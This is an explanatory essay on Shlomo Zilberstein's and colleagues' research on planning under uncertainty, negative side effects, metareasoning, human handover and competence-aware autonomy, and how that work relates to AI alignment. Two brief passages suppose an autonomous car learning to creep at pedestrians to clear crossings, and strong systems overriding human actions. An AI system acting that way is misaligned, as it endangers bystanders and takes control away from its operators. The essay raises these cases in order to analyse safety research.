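# Shlomo Zilberstein on safe and reliable autonomy, and its relation to AI alignment research

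## Why does Zilberstein think autonomous systems go wrong?

Shlomo Zilberstein, a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studies planning under uncertainty, or how a machine should choose its actions when it cannot be sure of their results. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and came to Amherst in 1993. That year he and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who later became prominent in AI safety, published *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action*. The paper is about controlling robots with anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer and tend to give a better one with more time. On his laboratory's page at UMass Amherst, Zilberstein asks what it means for an agent to be rational when it has too little knowledge or computing power to work out the best course of action. He also established the study of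 decentralized Markov decision processes, which extends planning to several decision-makers at once. ACM SIGAI (2025), the artificial intelligence group of a professional society for computing, gave him its Autonomous Agents Research Award. He has worked on self-driving cars with Nissan and on Mars rovers for NASA, and according to UMass Amherst's *Shlomo Zilberstein Featured as October Spotlight Scholar* (2025), his research has lately turned towards safety.

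That later work bears on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Much alignment research today concerns the goals and behaviour that large language models acquire in training. Zilberstein starts from planning instead, and he traces a good deal of unsafe behaviour to gaps in the agent's model, which is its internal description of the environment's possible states, what each action does, and what counts as reward or cost. He does not seem to have set this view out in any one place, but it runs through papers he wrote with others, above all Sandhya Saisubramanian, who moved from Amherst to Oregon State University, and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research.

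### The car and the puddle

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a carefully designed and tested self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules. On the road, though, it may drive through puddles without slowing down and splash people walking nearby.

Nothing in this car has broken. To see why, it helps to write its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states S (where the car is, how fast it is going), a set of actions A (turn, brake, carry on), a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of action a in state s leading to state s′, and a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. For tasks with a goal to reach, Saisubramanian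 and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the usual equations for the best policy:

V\*(s) = minₐ Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′)

The full cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average future cost from the states it may lead to, and the best policy always takes the action with the lowest full cost. Suppose the wet road takes ten minutes, the dry road takes fourteen, and cost is travel time. The best policy under this model is to take the wet road at full speed, even if that soaks a pedestrian beside the puddle. More computation will not change that, because the states do not record the pedestrian and the cost function does not count soaking one.

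In this literature, a city street is an "open world", a setting with features and events that the system's designers could not fully list in advance.

### Why every model is incomplete

The designers could add puddles to the model, but it would still omit something else. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that any model of a complex real-world setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people write it by hand or a machine learns it from data.

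Part of their case comes from Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which recalls two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. To start, a car engine needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action, such as causing a splash. Learning from data does not avoid these problems. Dietterich's rule of thumb is that a learned model's error rate rises with the model's complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so modelling every aspect of the world would need an extremely large amount of data. Simulators have the same weakness, since people build those too.

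Limits on computation also force designers to leave out details they know matter. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so thirty yes-or-no variables give over a billion states. Planners therefore often use a reduced model, which keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. It has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and a 0.02 probability at low speed. If the reduced model omits sliding and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, both speeds look equally safe and the robot has no reason to go slowly. If it then slides into the street, it has no plan for that situation and has to compute one there.

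A model can also fit the place where engineers tested a system but not the place where people use it. Robot vacuum cleaners can catch the hair of people lying on the floor, but this was discovered only after the product reached Asia. In a South Korean case that Saisubramanian and colleagues cite, the machine mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust. Self-driving cars face the same problem when they move between cities. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2018), written for the city of Boston, lists differences between the cities where the company and its partner Aptiv were testing, including traffic-light patterns, the number of cyclists and the rules for stopping to pick up passengers. nuTonomy also called local double-parking techniques "a source of surprising and interesting variation".

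Users also differ in which side effects they will tolerate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. If going round the rug made the job take ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt. The paper's formal model therefore makes the penalty for a side effect depend on the robot's path, the environment and a parameter for the user's tolerance. A designer can rarely determine the last two in advance.

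This doesn't excuse designers for overlooking a side effect as predictable as splashing pedestrians on a wet road. Saisubramanian and colleagues grant that developers could catch some side effects before release. But the argument implies that others will remain, so a deployed system needs some way to find out about them. Optimisation also makes gaps in the model more dangerous. Dietterich points out that the best solution often lies at the very edge of what the constraints allow, where a model is most likely to be wrong.

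### What the task needs and what bystanders need

Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, distinguishes missing information that is critical to the task from missing details that don't affect the task but lead to side effects. She describes the task-critical gaps as typically "known unknowns". A car may have no information about whether a particular road is closed today, but its designers know that roads close and can give it a probability to reason with. The details that lead to side effects are typically "unknown unknowns", which nobody thought to represent.

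The distinction affects how quickly anyone notices the problem. Engineers soon hear about closed roads because the car arrives late or not at all. The splashing takes longer to notice because the car arrives on time and the trip scores perfectly on every measure in its model.

### Negative side effects

The group calls such harms negative side effects, meaning undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the effects are "unmodeled" and formalize the definition. For a trajectory ζ (a sequence of states and actions) and an environment E, N(ζ, E) is the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in E. The agent may not know N. The same drive through a puddle could have a probability near one on a crowded street and zero on an empty one.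 The 2021 survey excludes system failures and side effects caused by deliberate attacks.

The 2019 paper on reduced models sorted side effects by four properties. The survey has seven:

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splash is unpleasant; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Somebody can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
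| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car can go round one puddle, but not if every road to its destination has them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot pushing boxes dirties rugs often in a home full of rugs and seldom elsewhere |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only one time in five |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not pick up the scratch |
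| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Birds standing in the road stop a car; a splash does not |

Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to justify withdrawing the product. They think discussion of side effects has often focused on catastrophes and overlooked lesser harms that happen far more often. They also point out that a robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall and still have no information that anyone minds.

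### Missing knowledge or a wrong objective?

If the robot has detected the scratch, one could equally say that its objective is wrong or that it lacks knowledge about the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that systems with misaligned objectives are more likely to cause side effects, but they use an example involving a flock of seagulls to argue that a side effect doesn't necessarily indicate misalignment.

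According to Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow*, Boston's gulls could stop nuTonomy's test cars by standing in the street, since the quiet electric cars did not bother them. Engineers then programmed the cars to creep forward and startle the birds. The company had previously tested in Singapore, where the cars had not encountered flocks. The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* adds that the system classified a dozen gulls together as one large unidentifiable object. Under the survey's interpretation, users had wanted the car to follow the rule "do not run into obstacles" all along, and the car only lacked the information that birds move if it edges towards them.

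Others classify side effects differently. The Zilberstein papers take the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016), which puts side effects under wrong objective functions, meaning ones that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps that grouping, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) likewise attributes side effects to designers who leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter.

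The phrase about perfect learning suggests asking whether the harm would go away if the agent knew everything about how the world works but kept the same objective. It would for the sidewalk robot, which could then plan for sliding, and it seems that it would for the seagulls. It would not for the puddle, because a car that only minimizes travel time would still take the wet road even if it could predict the splash exactly. The same is true of the dirty rug. The survey attributes the splash to a model that does not account for the "undesirability" of wetting pedestrians, which is part of the objective rather than a fact about physics. So the puddle, the group's leading example, looks more like a case of an incomplete objective than of missing knowledge.

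Even the seagull case is less clear than it appears, because pedestrians also tend to step aside when a car creeps towards them. A car that had learned this, and was told only to reach its destination quickly without hitting anything, might start creeping at people to clear them off crossings. The engineers approved creeping for birds and presumably would not for people, but the rule "do not run into obstacles" doesn't distinguish between the two. The rule was correct but incomplete, which hadn't mattered before the car learned that creeping works. The case is also unusual among side effects because the car needed to know how to clear the gulls to do its task, whereas Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 paper covers only side effects that leave the agent able to finish its task.

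Some of the disagreement is about words. The cost or reward function is part of an MDP, so an incomplete objective is also an incomplete model, and Saisubramanian lists incomplete objectives, constraints and action effects as separate causes. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 position paper, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise show how one cause can produce another. A person who does not realise that a robot could break a vase will write a goal that omits vases. In other cases the main problem is the model. If it wrongly treats breaking the vase as impossible, a robot told to spare the vase may break it anyway. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also expect learned models to shift the balance towards incomplete goals, because such models may come to represent vases and much else, while the people who set the goals know less about what the model contains and so leave more out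 of them.

It is also unclear whose wishes count. Saisubramanian and colleagues judge alignment by the user's goals, and argue that there is no alignment problem if a user learns of an unavoidable side effect and accepts the system as it is. But the passenger may well accept a splash that the pedestrian never agreed to. If alignment covers everyone the system affects, their claim still holds, but in fewer cases.

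Whether the agent is missing a fact or a penalty determines what information would fix the problem. More testing or a fuller model can supply a missing fact about gulls, but somebody has to tell the agent that people dislike getting wet, because data about water can't supply that penalty. The group's remedy in the 2022 paper amounts to repairing the objective. The agent learns a penalty, from human feedback among other sources, and adds it to its model as a second reward function. That repair depends on the rest of the model, because an agent whose states contain no pedestrians has nothing to attach the penalty to.

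## How does an agent know when to think longer or ask a person for help?

In many situations, thinking longer produces a better decision, though it would not have helped the car at the puddle. The agent has to judge when the improvement stops being worth the wait. This is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, and it was the subject of Zilberstein's doctoral thesis. He and his students later used metareasoning to watch for danger, and also studied when a machine should bring in a person. In each case the agent takes its own limits into account when it plans, though he does not seem to have presented this work as a single theory.

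### When to stop planning

To stop an anytime algorithm at the right moment, an agent needs a performance profile, which records how good the algorithm's answers tend to be after each amount of computing time. The basic rule is to keep computing as long as the expected gain in quality outweighs the loss from delay.

Suppose a robot's planner produces plans worth 60, 80, 88 and 91 points after one, two, three and four seconds, and each second of waiting costs 5 points:

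| Seconds of planning | Quality of plan | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 88 | 15 | 73 |
| 4 | 91 | 20 | 71 |

The third second of planning adds 8 points and the delay takes away 5, so the robot should keep planning. The fourth adds only 3, so the robot should stop at three seconds and act, even though its plan is still improving. If each second of delay took away 15 points, perhaps because a car was approaching, the robot should stop at two.

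Looking only one second ahead can make the agent stop too early. If quality were 60 after one second, 62 after two and 85 after three, the rule would stop after the first second with a net value of 55 and miss the 70 available after the third. Hansen and Zilberstein's *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001) therefore treats the choice of when to stop as a sequential decision problem and solves it with dynamic programming. The method also accounts for uncertainty about how fast the answer will improve and for the resources that checking uses.

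Some useful algorithms must be given their running time before they start, which is awkward for a robot that may be interrupted. The solution in Zilberstein's 1993 thesis and related papers is to run the algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer time limits. Suppose the limits are one, two, four and eight seconds. If the robot is interrupted just before the last run finishes, about fifteen seconds have passed and it has the answer from the four-second run. When the limits double in this way, the robot takes at most about four times as long as a single run that would give the same answer.

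Building performance profiles used to take a lot of preparatory work. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) avoided it by predicting an algorithm's progress while it runs on the current problem. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes have taken the subject further. In *Stop! Planner Time*, they learn the profiles of planners that solve Markov decision processes, and in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (2026), they train an agent to decide when, where and how to think.

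### Watching for danger while working

A stopping rule assumes that the model is good enough to plan with. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues instead assume that an agent will eventually meet a situation its simplified model can't resolve. Their system, which they applied to self-driving cars, alternates between a main decision process and a set of exception handlers, each meant for a particular kind of trouble. It uses metareasoning to choose which process should be in charge, rather than how long to plan.

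*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Svegliato, Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a system in which a task process works towards the goal while several safety processes run beside it, each recommending how to handle one specified safety concern. A conflict resolver arbitrates when their recommendations clash. The system is designed to limit both the severity of the safety concerns and the interference with the task.

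On a rover crossing a slope late in the day, a process that monitors the battery might recommend hurrying to a sunny spot, while one that monitors the wheels recommends slowing down. The resolver has to weigh the two recommendations. The task process does not need a model of batteries or wheel slip, so engineers could add a new safety process without rebuilding the task model. Svegliato and his co-authors applied the design to planetary rover exploration and found it effective in simulation. However, it covers only concerns that somebody has specified, so no process monitors for a hazard that nobody thought of.

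### Keeping the goal within reach

When neither more thinking nor an exception handler will do, the machine may need a person. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, points out that many machines sold as autonomous already do. A semi-autonomous system can act alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. He divides such systems into two types:

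- **Type I** systems plan as if they were the only actor. A Roomba vacuum cleaner may have no representation of the fact that somebody could carry it upstairs. The Curiosity rover enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain irregularities, and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan.
- **Type II** systems include human actions in their plans. A vacuum cleaner of this type could text its owner to ask for a lift to the second floor, then wait.

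A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. Otherwise it has reached a dead end, like a rover with a flat battery and no way to charge it. A type I system has no information about what people could do for it, so it can't guarantee through its own planning that it will stay in a live state. Its designers may still be able to prove that it will.

Zilberstein calls a type II system "strong" if it always maintains a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes. Such a system might idle to give a person more time to respond. It might also override a human action that would lead to a dead end, which gives the machine a good deal of authority over its operator.

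The guarantee holds only if people behave as the model of them assumes. At a minimum, Zilberstein assumes that the person will act eventually. If the model also assumes that drivers always respond within ten seconds, the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who has fallen asleep. Zilberstein acknowledges that people are hard to model, so this is another model that is bound to be incomplete. People learn, they tire, and they need time to switch their attention from something else. He cites driving research which found that drivers who don't scan a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough.

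Planning for a strong system puts staying in a live state ahead of efficiency. Suppose one route takes twenty minutes with a 1% chance of a dead end and another takes fifty minutes with none. The planner picks the longer route, and would even if the risk were one in a million. It is often impossible to work out a complete plan before setting off, but Zilberstein hypothesizes that a fairly small partial plan can cover safety completely while leaving the way to the goal unfinished. With such a plan, a rover might not yet have a route to the rock it is meant to study, but it would have a way to keep its battery charged from any position it could reach.

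Zilberstein uses "safe state" and "live state" almost interchangeably, but a live state is only one from which the system can still reach its goal. A car that splashes pedestrians throughout its trip stays in a live state because it can still reach its destination. A strong system therefore protects its mission, and it protects other people only when harming them would also end the mission.

### Handing over a car

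The idea of planning for a handover predates the 2015 paper. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues computed plans that specify when a robot should request a supervisor's attention or transfer control. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) applied this kind of planning to a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and needs its driver on the rest.

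Their model adds to each state who is in control. The person can drive everywhere, and a state is live if whoever is in control can drive there. A handover can also fail. When the car tries to pass control to the driver, the probability of arriving in a given place with the driver in charge is the probability that the car gets there multiplied by the probability that the driver takes over. So if the car is certain to reach a junction and the driver responds nine times in ten, there is a 10% chance that the car enters the next road still in control. If it can't drive that road, it has reached a dead end. A strong plan has to remove that chance, for example by taking a different route or stopping first.

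A second, more detailed planner manages the handover. The car has only noisy sensors to detect whether the driver is paying attention, so this planner uses a partially observable MDP, a version of the model for cases where the agent can't see the full state. It tracks the time left, the last message it sent and the driver's likely condition, then either chooses the next message, becoming more persistent as time runs out, or gives up and has the car pull over. The route planner takes the resulting odds of a successful handover into account.

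Wray and colleagues showed that the combined model provides the guarantees they required, and tested it on OpenStreetMap road data from ten cities. These maps are a fair test of route planning, but they contain no information on how distracted drivers respond to messages. The model also assumes the car can always abort safely, which might not be true in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

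In the 2016 model, the designers specify which roads the car can handle. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a system that learns, while operating, how much autonomy it can be trusted with in each situation, and acts at that level. The paper's main example has four levels. With no autonomy, a person performs the action. With verified autonomy, the system has to get approval first. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can override it. With unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone.

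The system keeps a list of the levels permitted for each action in each state. It also estimates, from experience, how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. Its competence is the level with the lowest expected cost if it knew the person's responses perfectly:

χ(s, a) = argminₗ Q(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

Here s is the current state (including the current level of autonomy), a is an action, l is a level of autonomy, and λᴴ stands for the true probabilities of the person's responses. Q is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and acting optimally afterwards. It is defined as in a Markov decision process, except that the cost includes human effort.

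Suppose a robot at a closed door loses 10 points if a person opens the door for it and 3 points if it asks for approval to open the door itself. If the person refuses, they have to open the door, and the robot loses the 10 points as well. If the chance of approval is one half, asking loses 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 points on average, so the robot should ask. If the chance is one in five, asking loses 11 points on average, so the robot should let the person open the door straight away. The robot needs a person's permission to try any level not yet on its list, even if experience suggests that a higher level would lose fewer points. Basich and colleagues call this rule gated exploration.

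They tested this on a simulated robot that delivers packages around a campus. It had to get past road crossings with varying traffic and past doors in three colours, where the meaning of a colour changed from building to building. At these obstacles the robot could at first only ask for approval or hand over. The table gives the percentage of actions at each level when the robot repeated the same delivery:

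| Level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| Supervised | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No autonomy | 12.5 | 25 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

By the end, the robot had stopped asking, and it acted alone where it could and left the rest to people. After 150 deliveries, it was choosing the best level in almost all the states it could still reach and in about 90% of all states. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 to come close to 100% of all states. The first version took roughly 275 responses from the human and the random version roughly 375, all from help the robot needed anyway. In a second simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane, and reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses.

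These percentages measure how well the system learned what its human would allow and what the downsides would be. They don't measure accidents. Basich and colleagues left experiments with real people to future work.

### Can an agent judge its own competence?

An agent with an incomplete model can be confidently wrong about its own abilities. In a competence-aware system, this problem is worst at the unsupervised level, where the planner predicts outcomes using only the agent's own model of the world. If that model leaves out ice, the planner treats an icy crossing the same as a dry one.

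A person protects the robot by refusing permission. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on this person and is only as competent as they believe it to be. If they underrate the robot, it will keep asking for help it does not need, and they will presumably let it cross the ice if they overrate it.

Human feedback can still expose some gaps in the model. Suppose the robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and has no way to represent the difference. A person who approves only push doors is consistent, but the answers look random to the robot. The original system would settle for low competence at doors, which is cautious but makes a lot of work for people. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) treats the apparent randomness as a clue that the model is missing a feature. Its algorithm finds a state where it can't confidently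 predict the person's response, then searches sensor data the model doesn't use for a feature that correlates with the responses. It adds the feature if this improves predictions on held-out data.

They tried this on a version of the campus robot that initially registered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered visibility, door size and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling, and gave a random response 5% of the time. With random deliveries, the improved robot came close to choosing the best level in every state. With a single repeated delivery, the original system chose the best level in less than 40% of the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the improved one. However, the improved robot never discovered in that test that visibility mattered, because it used only one crossing and had no others to compare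 it with.

The method depends on the person noticing what the robot misses, and on the robot having a sensor that records it. Basich and colleagues also assume that the person understands the robot well enough to stop actions it can't perform, and that the robot's model is "sufficiently correct" wherever it may act alone. The second assumption nearly rules out the objection in advance. A robot also stops getting feedback once it moves to unsupervised autonomy, as the simulated car did after it learned to pass the obstacle alone. If the road then changed, there would be no approvals or overrides to reveal the change. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, relaxes other assumptions, allowing for several operators with different abilities and for people who comment on what they expect the robot to do next.

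*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, including Zilberstein, 2021) describes how a robot can predict navigation failures from errors in its own perception. Serious failures are too rare to learn from directly, so the method splits the problem in two. One neural network learns where in a camera image the robot is likely to misjudge distance, by comparing the robot's estimates with readings from a depth camera that is only occasionally available. A second model learns how likely such errors are to cause navigation failures of different severity. The robot can then avoid a risky path without having crashed there first.

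The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence for each stretch of its map. Suppose the initial chance of failure on a path is 1%, and one image raises the estimate to 20%. A second such image raises it to about 86%, because each image indicates a much higher chance of failure than the initial 1%. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but two pictures of the same blank wall are hardly independent.

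In simulation, Rabiee and colleagues cut navigation failures by more than 80% compared with competence-aware planners that lack this kind of perception. They also tested the method on real robots. The method partly addresses the objection, because the robot's confidence is now based on a comparison with a better sensor as well as on its own model.

Later work by others also has robots account for uncertain perception when they plan. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), one planner rejects paths near regions where its vision model is unreliable, and the robot backs up and turns away if no safe path remains. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) covers a rover that plans with a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The rover carries out a restricted action only after observing that the action is permitted,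 so its safety does not depend on the planner being right. The safety proof requires sound observations, but the method also produced no hazardous actions in 5,000 simulated trials with observation error rates from 0.1% to 2%. The error rate measured on the rover itself was 0.72%.

Better perception does little to prevent the splash from the puddle, though, because the splash is not a navigation failure, and a passenger who doesn't mind it would have no reason to override the car.

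## How can an agent avoid harm that its model leaves out?

The car needs some other way to learn that the splash matters. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a method for machines already in use, which they extended in a 2022 journal paper. The method keeps the existing model of the task and adds a penalty for side effects. Engineers could instead rewrite the car's reward function whenever they discovered a side effect, but the new function might make the car drive worse or introduce new risks, so they would have to take the car off the road and test it again.

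### Learning a penalty

The method has three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback about which actions cause side effects, either from people or by trying actions out.
2. It fits a statistical model to the feedback and uses it to predict a penalty for every action in every state, including those that nobody has commented on.
3. It plans again with two ranked objectives: to do its task well, and then to keep the penalty low.

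The ranking is a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent pursues the lower objective only as far as the higher one allows. The fastest policy and the cleanest one are often different, so the user can grant some slack, which is the largest loss on the task that they will accept in order to reduce side effects. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

minimize V₂(π) subject to V₁(π) ≤ V₁\* + δ

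Here V₁ is the expected cost of the task, V₁\* is the lowest possible value of that cost, V₂ is the expected penalty, and δ is the slack. Suppose a car has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Penalty | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, many puddles | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Side streets, a few puddles | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring road, dry | 26 | 0 | 6 |

With no slack, the car has to take the main road. With three minutes of slack, it takes the side streets because the ring road would take too long. With six minutes, it takes the ring road.

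A user may not know how much slack to grant. Once the agent has learned the penalties, it can compute the smallest slack that avoids side effects. It plans as usual, then plans again with every penalized action banned. The slack is the difference in task cost between the two plans, which is 26 − 20 = 6 minutes in the example. If no plan is possible under the ban, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to set the slack. This method doesn't account for whether the delay is worth it. In the example, the first two minutes of delay remove 8 points of penalty and the next four remove only 2, so many people would probably settle for the side streets. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing users the results of several slack values and letting them choose.

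A simpler design would add the two objectives together, as minutes + w × penalty. If w is 1, the routes score 30, 24 and 26, and the car takes the side streets. If w is 3, it takes the ring road, and if w is 0.1, the main road. Somebody has to decide how many minutes a splash is worth, and whatever they decide, nothing limits how late the car may arrive. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a follow-up that Zilberstein did not co-write, nevertheless used a weighted sum. In one simulated city, where the robot couldn't avoid damaging some grass, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from about 36 to 49. A robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties averaged 51, so the learning robot had roughly learned what it should. But a user who would accept only a 10% delay could not have set that limit directly.

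### Which feedback works best?

In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated 15-by-15 grid worlds. In one, a robot pushed a box to a goal and incurred a penalty of 5 or 10 for crossing certain surfaces. In the other, a car scored 1 for moving fast and 2 for moving slowly, with lower scores being better. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. An oracle gave the feedback in place of a person.

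| Feedback | What it requires | How it biases the learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | A number for each action, which people can rarely supply | No sampling bias |
| Strict approval of random actions | A yes or no for each action, out of context | Mild side effects get the same penalty as severe ones |
| Lenient approval of random actions | The same | Mild side effects get no penalty |
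| Corrections | Constant supervision | Every action except the correction counts as harmful |
| Demonstrations | A limited number of complete runs | Any difference from the person's action counts as harmful, and other states get no information |
| Exploration | A simulator with penalties that a designer has set | The data come mostly from around the agent's usual route |

Demonstrations can bias what an agent learns. If a person turns left at a junction where turning right would have been just as harmless, an agent that planned to turn right will wrongly learn that turning right is harmful.

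Corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval achieved large reductions with 500 answers, while lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no information about mild harms. Demonstrations helped, but adding more didn't always minimize side effects, partly because some of the demonstrated behaviour exceeded the agent's slack. Exploration worked well after a reasonable number of runs, even though it covered the least ground. The agent most needs to know about side effects near its usual route, where it spends most of its time. If real-world exploration would be dangerous, the agent has to explore in a simulator.

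Strict approval performed worse when side effects were unavoidable. If every path to the goal crosses a surface that the box will dirty, the robot needs information about which surface matters less, and strict approval can't supply it.

All the methods also depend on what the agent's states include. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's states and left only its speed, the car learned less well. Driving fast brought a penalty in some places but not in others, and the car could not represent the difference.

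Five hundred answers is a lot to ask of a robot's owner. Anand and Saisubramanian tried to use people's time better by having the robot choose both where to ask for feedback and what kind to ask for. It concentrates on the kinds of states where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It picks a format based on how much it has learned from each one, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated domains, this method did at least as well as the alternatives. Combining formats was generally useful, but the order mattered. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task with breakable vases. A designer would find the best order hard to guess in advance, which is an argument for letting the robot choose as it goes. The feedback was again simulated or taken from an existing dataset, and Anand and Saisubramanian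 assumed that it was always accurate.

### Changing the surroundings

It is sometimes easier to change a robot's surroundings than to change the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. They propose that users make similar small changes to prevent side effects. A person could put a protective sheet over a rug so that the robot can keep pushing boxes across it.

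The robot first plans its task and shows the person some sample runs. From these the person works out what the robot will do and how much harm it will cause. If the harm exceeds what they are willing to tolerate, they pick the change with the highest value of

(reduction in penalty) − (cost of the change)

The robot then plans again in the changed surroundings. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process ends when the harm is tolerable or no remaining change is worth making.

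Suppose pushing a box over a rug of ten squares carries a penalty of 20. In the paper's simulation, a sheet costs 0.2 per square and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square, so the totals are 2 and 4. Either change eliminates the penalty, so the person should choose the sheet, which has a net benefit of 18 compared with 16 for removal.

Using a sheet also avoids having to check whether the robot still works. The robot's model doesn't include the rug, so covering it can't alter the robot's plan. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove this for any change that affects only features the plan doesn't depend on.

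In the box-pushing simulation, the simulated person had 24 possible changes and needed to see at most five sample runs to find one that prevented the side effect. This worked even when the robot could not have avoided the rug. In the 2022 paper's driving simulation, where driving fast over potholes gave passengers a bumpy ride, testing every available change eliminated the side effect after ten sample runs. Testing only four changes reduced it but did not eliminate it. Learning from feedback failed in this simulation because the car's states recorded only its location.

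Shaping also suits large numbers of machines. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated 10 to 300 cars and found that the benefit grew with the number of cars, since filling a pothole helps every car that passes. Feedback would require somebody to supervise each car. But shaping requires someone who controls the surroundings, such as a householder who can cover a rug. A pedestrian who keeps getting splashed can't drain the road. The person also has to predict the robot's behaviour correctly from a few runs, and a permanent change may get in the way of other robots or later tasks.

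### What users say they would accept

Both approaches assume that people care about minor side effects and will help to reduce them. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein studied this in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). They recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and invited 300 of them to take the main surveys. They got about 180 valid responses on each of two systems, a household robot and a self-driving car.

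Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report that 77% of respondents would tolerate a robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. About half said such side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem persisted.

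About 74% were also willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 92.5% would install a sensor that slowed the car for potholes. Most of those willing to use the sheet would pay $10 for it, and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk on the same research, Saisubramanian (2021) added that people were generally willing to accept a longer route, especially in the car, since human drivers also take detours to avoid rough roads. Their willingness to accept longer routes gives some support to the idea of slack.

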